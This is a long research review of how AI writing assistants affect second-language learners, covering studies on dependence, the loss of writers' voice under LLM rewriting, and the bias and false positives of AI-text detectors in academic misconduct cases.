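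How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although their scores on the first test were similar. Participants also had little at stake, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found worse results after AI help, but none of the three experiments tested language learners.

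The best-known experiment on writing is weaker evidence. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of their brains was least closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who went from ChatGPT to writing without tools still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign of accumulating "cognitive debt".

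Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on*, a reply to that paper, that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. The fourth session reused the writers' earlier essay topics, and no group kept its old tool for comparison, so familiarity with the topic could explain some of the changes. The original paper also gives opposite answers in two places about who quoted more accurately in that session. The critics also doubt that quoting a sentence from memory is a good test of learning.

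People can't be expected to remember sentences they didn't compose. The participants' forgetting shows that ChatGPT did much of the composing, but they might still have been able to write a good essay alone. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* describes its findings as preliminary and notes that the participants came from a few neighbouring universities. The study was not designed to test whether second-language writers lose English by using an assistant.

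### Trials with second-language writers

Trials with language learners have had less dramatic results. In the German trial described earlier, one round of AI comments did not make the pupils' next essay measurably better or worse.

Myung, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Scaffolding Breaks*, followed younger and weaker writers for longer. They gave 157 Korean eighth-graders, most of them at A2 or below, a chatbot called WriteAid for two writing tasks over six weeks. Pupils could type a sentence in Korean, or in a mix of Korean and English, and the chatbot would give hints to guide them towards the English. Two or three weeks later, the pupils wrote about the same topic again without help from AI or their teacher.

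The researchers then checked how many of the sentences pupils had built with WriteAid reappeared correctly in the test. High scorers reused 65.8% of theirs, middle scorers 37.8% and low scorers 14.0%. In class, 86% of the low scorers' assisted sentences had been grammatical.

These percentages are weaker evidence of dependence than they look, for two reasons. Myung and colleagues formed the three groups from marks on the same test, so the low group was bound to contain pupils who had written few correct sentences. The study also had no class that worked without AI, so it can't rule out that beginners forget most sentences within three weeks however they produced them.

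The records of what pupils typed are more useful. High scorers often asked for a single word or checked a sentence they had already written, while low scorers more often asked for part or all of a sentence. The middle and low groups also showed confusion or annoyance about three times as often as the high group. Some pupils answered hint after hint with "I don't know". WriteAid withheld answers to make pupils think, and Myung and colleagues conclude that this discouraged the weaker ones and made them more reliant on the tool. They also found that the teacher had more trouble seeing who was struggling because everyone's sentences had improved. A tool that protects learning in mathematics may therefore fail to protect it for beginners in English, who can lack the vocabulary to use a hint.

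Han and Wang's trial comes closer to testing what a learner gives up by choosing an assistant over a teacher. Its 109 students were in three classes. One received AI feedback, one received a teacher's feedback and the third alternated between them. The AI class did better than the teacher's class on both revisions (*d* = 0.96 and 0.58) but worse on a new story at the end (*d* = 0.59).

This pattern would be expected if AI helped with the text at the expense of learning, but the results of the students who alternated complicate that explanation. They had half as much AI feedback as the AI class, so they should have finished between the other two classes. Instead, the teacher's class beat them by more than it beat the AI class (*d* = 0.81). Han and Wang also compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random, so differences between the classes may account for some of the result.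 Because every class received feedback, the trial can show that the teacher taught more than the AI did, but not that AI left anyone worse off.

The timing of feedback may matter as well. In *From product scoring to online language processing*, Wu, Mohd Kasim and Abd Razak (2026) randomly assigned 297 Chinese university students to three groups. One received AI comments after finishing each draft, another received up to three short comments while writing, and the third received only the marking criteria. The comments during writing appeared when a student's pauses or deletions suggested a problem, and pointed to it without supplying new wording.

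Two weeks after the last assisted session, everyone wrote an essay without AI. Students who had received comments while writing scored about two points higher than those who had received them afterwards (*d* = 0.38). They also paused more often between sentences and revised more whole clauses. This gives some support to the idea that noticing problems for oneself is worth practising. However, the two groups' comments differed in number and length as well as timing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

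Six weeks is still short for learning a language, and Feng, Li and Zhang (2025) found in *What does AI bring to second language writing?* that most experiments in the field were brief. Longer experiments are hard to run. For *Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues recruited 24 non-native students who had just arrived in the United States and gave some of them a more advanced assistant for six months. The groups ended up using AI about equally because everyone could get it elsewhere, and only 15 students finished.

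The monthly essays of those 15 students improved in ideas and fluency but not in accuracy. How often they used AI was unrelated to their scores, but students who said they analysed its suggestions scored higher than those who said they skimmed and accepted them. With so few people this is only a hint, and better writers may be better at analysing suggestions. Like the fractions experiments, though, it suggests that how people use an assistant matters more than how often they use it.

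### What learners report and what they choose

Learners themselves worry about dependence. Grunwald quotes a study by Hwang and colleagues (2025), which combined four datasets and concluded that AI can support second-language writing and adapt to individual learners. But the learners feared an "unhealthy reliance" that would hold back their development, and one said, "I become lazy and do not want to use my brain". *PAUSE* cites a 2024 study in which university students who used ChatGPT heavily reported finding it increasingly hard to retain what they had learned.

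All of this evidence is self-reported. It is reasonable evidence that some learners feel less willing to work unaided, which is part of the definition of dependence. It is much weaker evidence about ability, since people who feel lazy may write as well as before, and the Turkish students overestimated how much they had learned.

Grunwald reports that in August 2025 MIT recommended its course Foundations of Academic and Professional Writing to more than 40 students, based on their English test results, and that five took it. He suspects that the others are letting AI fix their English instead, though he calls the evidence circumstantial and says their departments may not be encouraging them to enrol.

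ChatGPT's existence alone can't explain the empty places, because by Grunwald's account the English classes were almost full in the autumn of 2024, when ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years. In a 2023 survey, more than 80% of the non-native students who responded said they would be more likely to take a recommended class if their department promoted such classes more. Some of the absent students may also have decided, like the chemist, to spend the time on their research.

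### If the assistant is always there

One objection to the experiments described above is that they test people without AI, although most people who write with an assistant now will probably still have one in the future. If so, the tests measure performance in a situation that seldom arises. *Writing in the AI era*, a position paper on second-language writing, argues that AI changes what it means to write and to learn to write in another language. It says that AI can make the genres of an academic discipline accessible to more people, but lists the loss of writing skills among the risks.

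For the chemist's papers, the objection is convincing. She doesn't need to produce every sentence herself, and the hours she would have spent on articles and prepositions can go into chemistry. People can usually read a second language better than they can write it, so she may well recognise a good sentence that she couldn't have written. Insisting that she write unaided would bring back extra work that native speakers never had to do.

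The objection is weaker when she has to speak. She can prepare a talk about her paper with an assistant, but when someone in the audience asks a question, she has only seconds to find the words for her reply. If she has stopped composing English in writing, she has also given up a slower, more private way to practise those words. None of the trials above tested speech, so how much this matters is unknown.

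Exams are another exception, at least for now. The Korean pupils had to write their essay again with no tool, and the student in the earlier example will have to do the same next summer. Schools could allow assistants in exams, and that might be sensible for some subjects. A language exam is harder to change in this way because it is meant to test what the candidate can do in the language.

Even someone who always has an assistant must be able to check its work. In 1983, the psychologist Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which a system that takes over a task weakens the skills people need when the system fails. Stepanyan applies this idea to writing. Hossain cites a similar argument by Warschauer and colleagues that writers must already be competent to use AI well, and that less proficient learners are more likely to accept its suggestions uncritically.

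One of the Korean pupils wrote "I want to introduce Poeun art hole", apparently meaning a concert hall. The teacher required a relative pronoun somewhere in the essay, so the pupil asked WriteAid to add one. It produced "I want to introduce a place that is Poeun art hole". To reject that sentence, the pupil would have had to know that it didn't need a relative clause and that "hole" was still the wrong word.

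## Voice: what assistants change in how a writer sounds

Voice is the impression of a particular author that readers get from the choices made in a text. An assistant can get the English right and still return a text that no longer sounds like its writer. The "real earful" that a language model wrote into the Japanese pupil's diary entry is good English, but it makes the story sound as if someone else were telling it.

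### What scholars mean by voice

In *Voice in Digital Discourse*, Matsuda (2011) describes voice as "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible". A comedian who impersonates a politician copies only a few habits, and the audience recognises the politician from those. Writers have such habits too, whether or not they choose them, so Matsuda thinks every student already has a voice. Students need to learn which habits the language makes available and how readers will interpret them.

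*Writing and Identity* (Ivanic, 1998) treats writing as an act of identity. Jamali and Najafpour Sani quote Ivanic's distinction between the autobiographical self, the identity people bring to their writing, and the discoursal self, the impression of themselves they convey in a text. An assistant edits only the discoursal self. The two selves can differ greatly even without AI, since students often feel that the self in academic prose is alien to them.

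*Knowing Students and Hearing Their Voices in Writing* (Amicucci and Neely, 2020) quotes Tardy's view that writer and reader construct a voice together. In one of Tardy's studies, teachers who watched a video of a student before reading the student's work formed a better impression of the writer's intelligence and ability than teachers who had only the text.

Researchers who study voice by counting features of a text usually use Hyland's categories. Hyland (2008), in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, studied 240 research papers from eight disciplines and divided the signs of a writer's presence into two groups, stance and engagement. Stance is how writers present themselves and their judgements. It includes hedges (*perhaps*), boosters (*definitely*), expressions of attitude (*remarkable*) and the word *I*. Engagement is how writers bring readers in, for example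 by asking a question or writing *we* to mean "you and I". The review *Voice features in academic texts* (2016) warns against putting too much weight on features like first-person pronouns, and a text with no *I* can still have a voice.

Voice is easy to confuse with correctness, fluency, accent and originality. The instructions on a tax form are correct and fluent but don't sound like any particular person. An accent in writing means traces of the author's first language, such as the missing articles in some Japanese authors' English. These traces can contribute to voice if readers notice them, though the author may be glad to lose them. Originality concerns ideas, and a student can make a familiar argument in a way that her classmates would recognise as hers.

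Elbow (2014), in *Voice in Writing Again Embracing Contraries*, summarises critics who argue that voice is a misleading metaphor because what people mistake for a self is a product of their culture. Even if these critics are right, readers still form an impression of the author, and an assistant can change it.

### One paragraph, two edits

*The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) includes part of an essay by an upper-intermediate (B2) Chinese student, alongside GPT-4o's polished version. The student wants to ban smoking in restaurants. In the table, the second column shows the student's text with only the errors corrected, as a cautious proofreader might do, and the third shows GPT-4o's version of the same point.

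| The student's sentence | Errors corrected | GPT-4o's version | What GPT-4o altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should smoking be banned at all the restaurants? | Should smoking be banned in all restaurants? | The question "has sparked considerable debate" | Engagement: the student no longer asks the reader anything |
| I hate them who smoke at the restaurant. | I hate people who smoke in restaurants. | Removed | Stance: the anger is gone |
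| Firstly it does harm to everyone. | Firstly, it does harm to everyone. | Smoking "exposes non-smokers to secondhand smoke" | Argument: the claim is narrower and has a specific reason |
| Secondly, I think it is an irresponsible behavior. | Secondly, I think it is irresponsible behavior. | The smoke is "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard" | Certainty: everyone's agreement replaces "I think" |

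The errors are small and involve prepositions, articles, a pronoun and a comma. GPT-4o fixed them but also changed nearly everything else. Its "dining establishments" are harder to picture than restaurants.

Some of these changes improve the essay. Secondhand smoke is a better reason than "harm to everyone", and an examiner might well mark the student down for "I hate". But the student didn't think of the better reason or choose to sound calm. The new version is also no more original, since the student's "different people hold different views" and the new version's "has sparked considerable debate" are both stock phrases.

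### What rewriting removes

Liu and Zhu had four models polish 106 such essays by students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, then counted some of Hyland's features. The figures are averages per 1,000 words.

| | Students | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that include the reader (*we*, *you*, *our*) | 17.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Rhetorical questions | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
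| Hedges | 8.0 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Boosters | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

All four models removed most of the words that include the reader. On average, every model also used fewer boosters (words that express certainty) than the students had, and DeepSeek added hedges. In another essay, though, Qwen made the student sound more certain by changing "I am for" to "I strongly advocate".

The instructions explain some of this. The researchers asked for the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse" and acknowledge that a neutral request might have had a different effect. They defend the wording as the kind of request students make. But even elite academic English doesn't require so much cutting. Hyland found that *you* is rare in research papers, but authors rely heavily on *we* to include their readers.

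Liu and Zhu also argue that the models made the students sound alike, because the essays varied less after polishing. With Gemini, the standard deviation for words that include the reader fell from 22.9 to 3.2. This is weak evidence, since a count that drops close to zero has little room to vary. With the other three models, the variation in these words grew relative to the average.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models make texts alike. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and then revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to three models, then compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%, while the models cut pronouns by 40%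 to 60% and replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. When the essays were mapped by meaning, the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, but the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction.

Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes even when they asked for minimal edits, but their "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The prompt that asked only for grammar corrections is a fairer test, and without the expert's comments it changed the meaning very little. With the comments, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the meaning about three times as much, perhaps because they were following the expert's advice about content.

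Asking an assistant to correct grammar can still change a writer's meaning. One student had concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, which undermines the conclusion that America is not ready.

### What writers notice

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked people how they felt about their assisted essays. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use as they liked. Twelve of those 55 refused to let it write any of the essay. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, including those who had only asked for information or advice, and the other 27 as heavy users.

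Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice. They were about as satisfied with the result and didn't report an easier time writing. Light users gave ratings similar to those of people who had written alone.

Heavy users' essays were also about 69% more likely than the control group's to take no side on the question. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays fail to convey what their writers thought. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write. This self-selection could also have affected the ratings of voice and creativity, although people are unlikely to feel that text they didn't write is in their own voice.

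Nobody knows whether non-native speakers would answer the same way. They might notice the loss less, or feel that the assistant had finally said what they meant. But if they are equally satisfied, they have little reason to ask for their own wording back, and a company that trains its assistant on users' approval will not learn of the loss.

### Towards whose English?

Some assistants suggest words while people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested such suggestions with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. The researchers randomly assigned them to write with or without short suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

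On average, the Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw in a task, and the Americans accepted 19%. Suggestions made up about half of the Indians' finished text and 42% of the Americans'. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first when the topic was food, and Christmas first when it was festivals. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Five of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about Christmas, almost the same proportion as the three of 24 who received none.

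The suggestions had more effect on how people described their own customs. One participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned sweets, new clothes and "joyous celebrations". An unassisted essay on biryani specified the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples, and different people wrote them, so they illustrate the change but don't measure it.

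In a computer comparison, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. A program that classified writers as Indian or American from their emails alone was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. The emails were requests for leave, which seldom mention food or festivals, so the suggestions must have affected more than the choice of topic.

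The Americans' texts also became more like one another, so the model was partly moving everyone towards its own style. Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones to see who had moved further. The Indians had moved towards the Americans (*d* = 0.22) more than the Americans had towards the Indians (*d* = 0.12), though both shifts are small. Corrected grammar can't explain them, because the Indians' error rate did not fall significantly.

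These participants worked on an English-language website, and the researchers expected them to write English fluently. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions can change the style of people who don't need help with the language, but not whether learners who know less English would follow suggestions more often.

If assistants push everyone towards one kind of English, traces of writers' first languages should be disappearing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* looked for these traces in the abstracts of computing papers. The researchers trained two models to identify an author's language from eight options, including American and British English, and tested them on 1,200 abstracts. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

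| Abstracts from | First model correct | Second model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63% | 59% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT could have had much influence, while better machine translation was spreading. The later decline was not statistically significant. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, but Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before. British authors also became harder to identify, and the second model mostly misclassified them as American.

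The researchers inferred each author's language from names and workplaces, and they had only 50 abstracts per language in each period, so the results for single languages are uncertain. When they had models rewrite the oldest abstracts, the share identified correctly fell to between 38% and 57%. They regard this drop as an upper limit on the effect, because real authors don't use models to fully rewrite every abstract.

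The models detected something closer to accent than to voice. A Japanese engineer may be delighted that no one can guess where she learned English. The fading of these traces is evidence that academic English is becoming more uniform, but not that anyone has lost something they wanted to keep.

### Is voice worth protecting?

A researcher whose papers are repeatedly rejected because of their English may not care whether they sound like her. She wants reviewers to read them. The 2021 survey of environmental scientists suggests that such rejections are common among non-native speakers.

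It isn't clear that a strong voice would help a non-native writer. Amicucci and Neely describe a study in which Helms-Park and Stapleton found no relation between strength of voice and quality in essays that first-year students wrote in a second language. Zhao and Llosa repeated the study with essays from a New York State exam and found a relation. The answer may depend on what counts as voice. One of the three dimensions of voice in Zhao (2011) is how clearly the writer presents the central point. An assistant that deletes every *I* could therefore still strengthen a writer's voice in this respect by clarifying a muddled argument.

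This is a good reason to use an assistant but a weaker reason to accept a full rewrite. A paper can have correct grammar and still keep its author's hedges and emphasis. The researcher would need to know whether reviewers accept a merely corrected paper as readily as a polished one, but none of these studies tested that.

Teachers and editors can also insist on standard English. Matsuda accepts that unconventional usage can mark a writer as an outsider and damage her credibility. An established scholar can easily praise a student's distinctive English when it is the student who will face the consequences. Language on the Move's *Losing voice in academic writing* replies that many academic readers are not monolingual English speakers. Even if that is true, it won't help a student whose examiner expects standard English.

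A more practical reply is that standard English leaves room for a voice. The published authors Hyland studied hedge, express surprise and say *we*. Polishing also doesn't guarantee acceptance. *Identity in Written Discourse* (Matsuda, 2015) describes interviews in which writing instructors' ideas about an author's ethnicity influenced which texts they saw as non-standard. Some readers will also suspect that a very polished text came from a machine.

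Defenders of assistants can point out that people override writers' voices too. Amicucci and Neely quote the writer Shirley Geok-lin Lim, who argues that when teachers ask students for "voice", they mean a uniform one that is "amazingly unethnically identified". Abdulhai and colleagues cite a copyediting handbook that favours small edits which preserve the author's voice, but the handbook doesn't show what editors actually do. Their own experiment doesn't compare a model with an editor, because the human participants revised their own writing.

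A fair comparison would give an editor and a model the same draft and instructions. Until someone runs one, the best reason to worry more about models is that their effects accumulate across writers. Editors have different tastes, so they change different authors' work in different ways. Three models from three companies moved the student essays in a common direction, and such models have far more users than any editor has authors. A good editor also asks what the author meant before changing a passage. An assistant could do the same, but the models in these experiments returned a new text without asking.

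The hardest case is a learner who can't yet express the voice she has. Matsuda studied a Japanese writer with a distinctive voice in her own language and found that the features that created it had no counterparts in English. A Japanese learner at A2 level may sound childish in English without meaning to, and an assistant's wording could be closer to how she sounds in Japanese than anything she can write alone.

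However, limited English doesn't always hide a writer's voice. Hanauer, whose work Amicucci and Neely also describe, found that readers and a computer analysis could recognise which poems came from the same second-language writer. Learners can also develop a voice with help. *Blessed in my own way* follows a Japanese student who used classroom dialogue to build the voice she wanted in English.

An assistant could support that kind of work by offering several wordings and explaining how each would sound. More simply, Liu and Zhu suggest teaching students to ask an assistant to correct their grammar but keep their questions and their *I*. They didn't test this, but the student who wrote about smoking could easily try it. The student would still have to decide whether "I hate people who smoke in restaurants" sounds forthright or rude to an English-speaking examiner, which is hard to judge in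 a second language.

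## How readers and detection tools judge assisted writing

Readers may mark down a non-native writer for mistakes in her own English, but if an AI assistant corrects them, readers may decide that a machine wrote the text. Taubenheim describes both problems in scientific publishing, where non-native researchers have reported that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, may wrongly flag their writing. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that editors now screen submissions with these tools, and some writers say the tools have led to false accusations.

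### Why simple English can look like a machine's

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A four-word phrase whose words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.8. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 1/100 raises the perplexity to about 6.3. Language models tend to choose likely words, so detectors that measure perplexity treat a low value as a sign of AI writing.

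A learner with a small vocabulary also chooses likely words, because she doesn't know the unlikely ones. Her grammatical mistakes should make her text less predictable, so the writer most at risk may be someone whose English is simple but correct.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

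The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so the researchers also changed the vocabulary of each set. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate for those essays rose to 57%. This is good evidence that word choice caused much of the gap, but the samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to score the words.

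### Later tests of the bias

Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, built their own detectors and trained them on 10,000 essays by people taking the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and 10,000 by ChatGPT. The best detector was almost 100% accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Hao (2026), also at ETS, argues in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that carefully developed detectors need not be biased. But a testing organisation, unlike a teacher with a commercial detector, knows the essay questions in advance and has thousands of genuine answers to train on. Hao also warns that some detectors may make more errors with second-language writers.

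In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This comparison is fairer than the 2023 one because the applicants were answering largely the same questions. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme usually write English well, so the result may not hold for a pupil at A2 level.

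Text length may also matter for such a pupil. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin told Liang and colleagues in response that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Many beginners' homework assignments are that short.

Other recent tests still find a bias against non-native speakers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detection systems flagged learners' essays more often. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three popular detectors, including GPTZero, on scientific abstracts and found that their errors disproportionately affected non-native speakers.

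The choice of detector probably explains much of this disagreement. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The four detectors that relied on simple word statistics flagged nearly everything, while Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost nothing. The study can't show bias against non-native speakers because it included no manuscripts by native speakers, and a detector with a high false-positive rate could flag both groups equally often.

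Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version a human editor had corrected. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. Paying for a human editor may therefore make a writer more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector others run on her work.

### Polished text

In 2023, non-native writers could often avoid being flagged by asking ChatGPT to improve their vocabulary, but with current detectors this is more likely to get them flagged. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash refine 642 published abstracts and ran two commercial detectors on both versions. In a similar study of letters to a dermatology journal, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) reported in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial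 intelligence detection”* that letters polished by ChatGPT were flagged about as often for American authors as for authors from three Asian countries. The table compares these results with those for the TOEFL essays.

| Texts | Detector | Flagged before polishing | Flagged after polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays | Seven detectors from 2023 | 61% | 12% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 | GPTZero | 0% | 38% |
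| Abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 64% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25 | GPTZero | 9% | 49% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25 | Pangram | 15% | 80% |
| Dermatology letters | Several detectors | 0–3% | 75–85% |

The flags on unpolished abstracts from 2023 to 2025 may be correct, because some of the abstracts' authors had probably used AI. Karr and colleagues also told Gemini to rewrite the prose and make at least some changes, so their results don't show what happens when an assistant only corrects grammar. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) object that the dermatology study used an American workplace as a proxy for being a native English speaker.

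If writers from every background face the same risk of being flagged once they polish a text, the detector isn't biased in the sense Liang and colleagues meant. It may still flag non-native speakers more often because they have more reason to polish. But someone who wants to cheat can disguise AI text with a program called a "humanizer". After Karr and colleagues ran the rewritten abstracts through one, the detectors caught at most about 4% of them.

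### How many accusations are false

Even if a detector has a low false-positive rate, most of its accusations can be wrong when nearly all writers are honest. Suppose 1,000 students submit an essay and 900 of them wrote it themselves. A detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays and catches 80% of the machine-written ones. It flags 9 honest students and 80 dishonest ones, so about 10% of the accusations are false. If 990 students had written their own essays, the same detector would flag about 10 honest students and 8 dishonest ones, and more than half of the accusations would be false.

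Now suppose the rules allow students to polish their English with an assistant, and 200 of the 900 honest students do so. If the detector flags 38% of polished essays, as GPTZero did with the older abstracts, 76 of these students will be falsely accused, along with 7 of the 700 who worked alone, so 83 of the 163 accusations would be false.

The best detectors now wrongly flag far less than 1% of text written without AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or about one in 10,000. That should reassure students who write without AI, although the result comes from web pages rather than learners' essays. A low error rate doesn't protect students who had permission to use an assistant, because they can be wrongly accused even when the detector correctly finds that AI changed their wording.

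Some American universities are turning away from detectors, as Chopra (2026) reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*. Hao considers bans an overreaction and recommends checking a detector's result against other evidence, such as a log of the writer's keystrokes.

### Whom human readers suspect

Teachers and employers also have their own suspicions. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) uses the term "perceptual harms" for cases where the appearance of AI use leads people to treat social groups differently, whether or not anyone used AI. In one experiment, 272 people in the United States judged press releases supposedly written by freelancers with names like Jun Liu or Brett Larsen. Humans had written them all, but the researchers had made half sound more like AI by adding wordy descriptions and rare synonyms, such as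 changing "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers".

Participants suspected AI in 42.0% of the texts under East Asian names and 35.1% of those under White American names. The difference was statistically significant in a simple analysis but not in one that accounted for writing style, so it is weak evidence that readers suspect foreigners more. In another experiment, men drew more suspicion than women by about the same margin. A name is also a poor indicator of a writer's first language.

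The link between suspicion and hiring was much clearer. Participants' willingness to hire a freelancer averaged about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a human had written the text and about 40 when they were sure it was AI. The drop was similar for both sets of names. Some of it may reflect readers deciding that AI wrote a text because they disliked it. The question about AI may also have made participants more suspicious than an employer would normally be. Still, a learner who replaces plain words with rarer ones from a thesaurus could make her English look more like AI writing without using AI.

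Isley and colleagues found a similar penalty in real admissions decisions. AI had improved applicants' essays, especially those of international applicants, but in 2023 and 2024, applicants who used it were admitted less often than similar applicants who didn't. The gap was about 3.5 percentage points for a typical user, or 6 points after adjusting for the better quality of the essays. Unmeasured differences between applicants may account for part of this gap. Some penalty is fair, because applicants had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. In 2025, 69% of international applicants submitted at least one AI-written essay, compared with 39% of American applicants.

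The programme didn't use a detector, so any penalty for AI must have come from its readers. In a separate test, admissions staff did better than chance at recognising AI essays, but about a third of the essays they suspected were ones that GPTZero had not classified as AI-written. Staff gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality and for whether AI had written them. A strong non-native writer who used no AI could therefore lose marks if readers suspected the essay.

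Some readers are much better judges. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes a study by Russell and colleagues in which five people who used language models daily made one mistake on 300 articles. By contrast, raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* correctly identified only 17% of the human-written texts, though there were just 30. A student usually cannot know which kind of reader she has.

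### Rules and disputed cases

Taubenheim reports that most publishers let authors use AI for light editing of grammar and clarity if they disclose it. Universities vary more. The public policy programme banned AI in applications, while other institutions ask students to declare any use and describe it briefly. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, rejected a complaint from a student who had left their AI use off a declaration form and received zero for a dissertation.

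The OIA reached a different decision about an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. The student had used the writing tool Grammarly, believing this was allowed because English was not their first language. After an oral examination, the university gave the work zero and required the student to resubmit it. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the university had not shared its evidence beforehand or given the student a chance to explain how they had worked. The OIA upheld the complaint and recommended that the university reconsider the case, but did not decide whether the student had broken the rules.

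Another student told examiners that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, made the student retake the module and lowered their degree mark by 10%. The OIA partly upheld the complaint. It found that the university had misrepresented the student's words, not looked at drafts and not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. But it accepted a separate finding of collusion, because another person had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

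Aformeziem writes in *Catching the wrong students* (2026) that a substantial body of research shows that detection is less reliable for non-native speakers. That claim is too strong given the later results, but the university should still have considered the possibility. The OIA's *Casework note* tells universities that they must prove misconduct and that the student need not disprove it. It also advises them to consider whether they are suspicious of a writing style only because English is not the student's first language.

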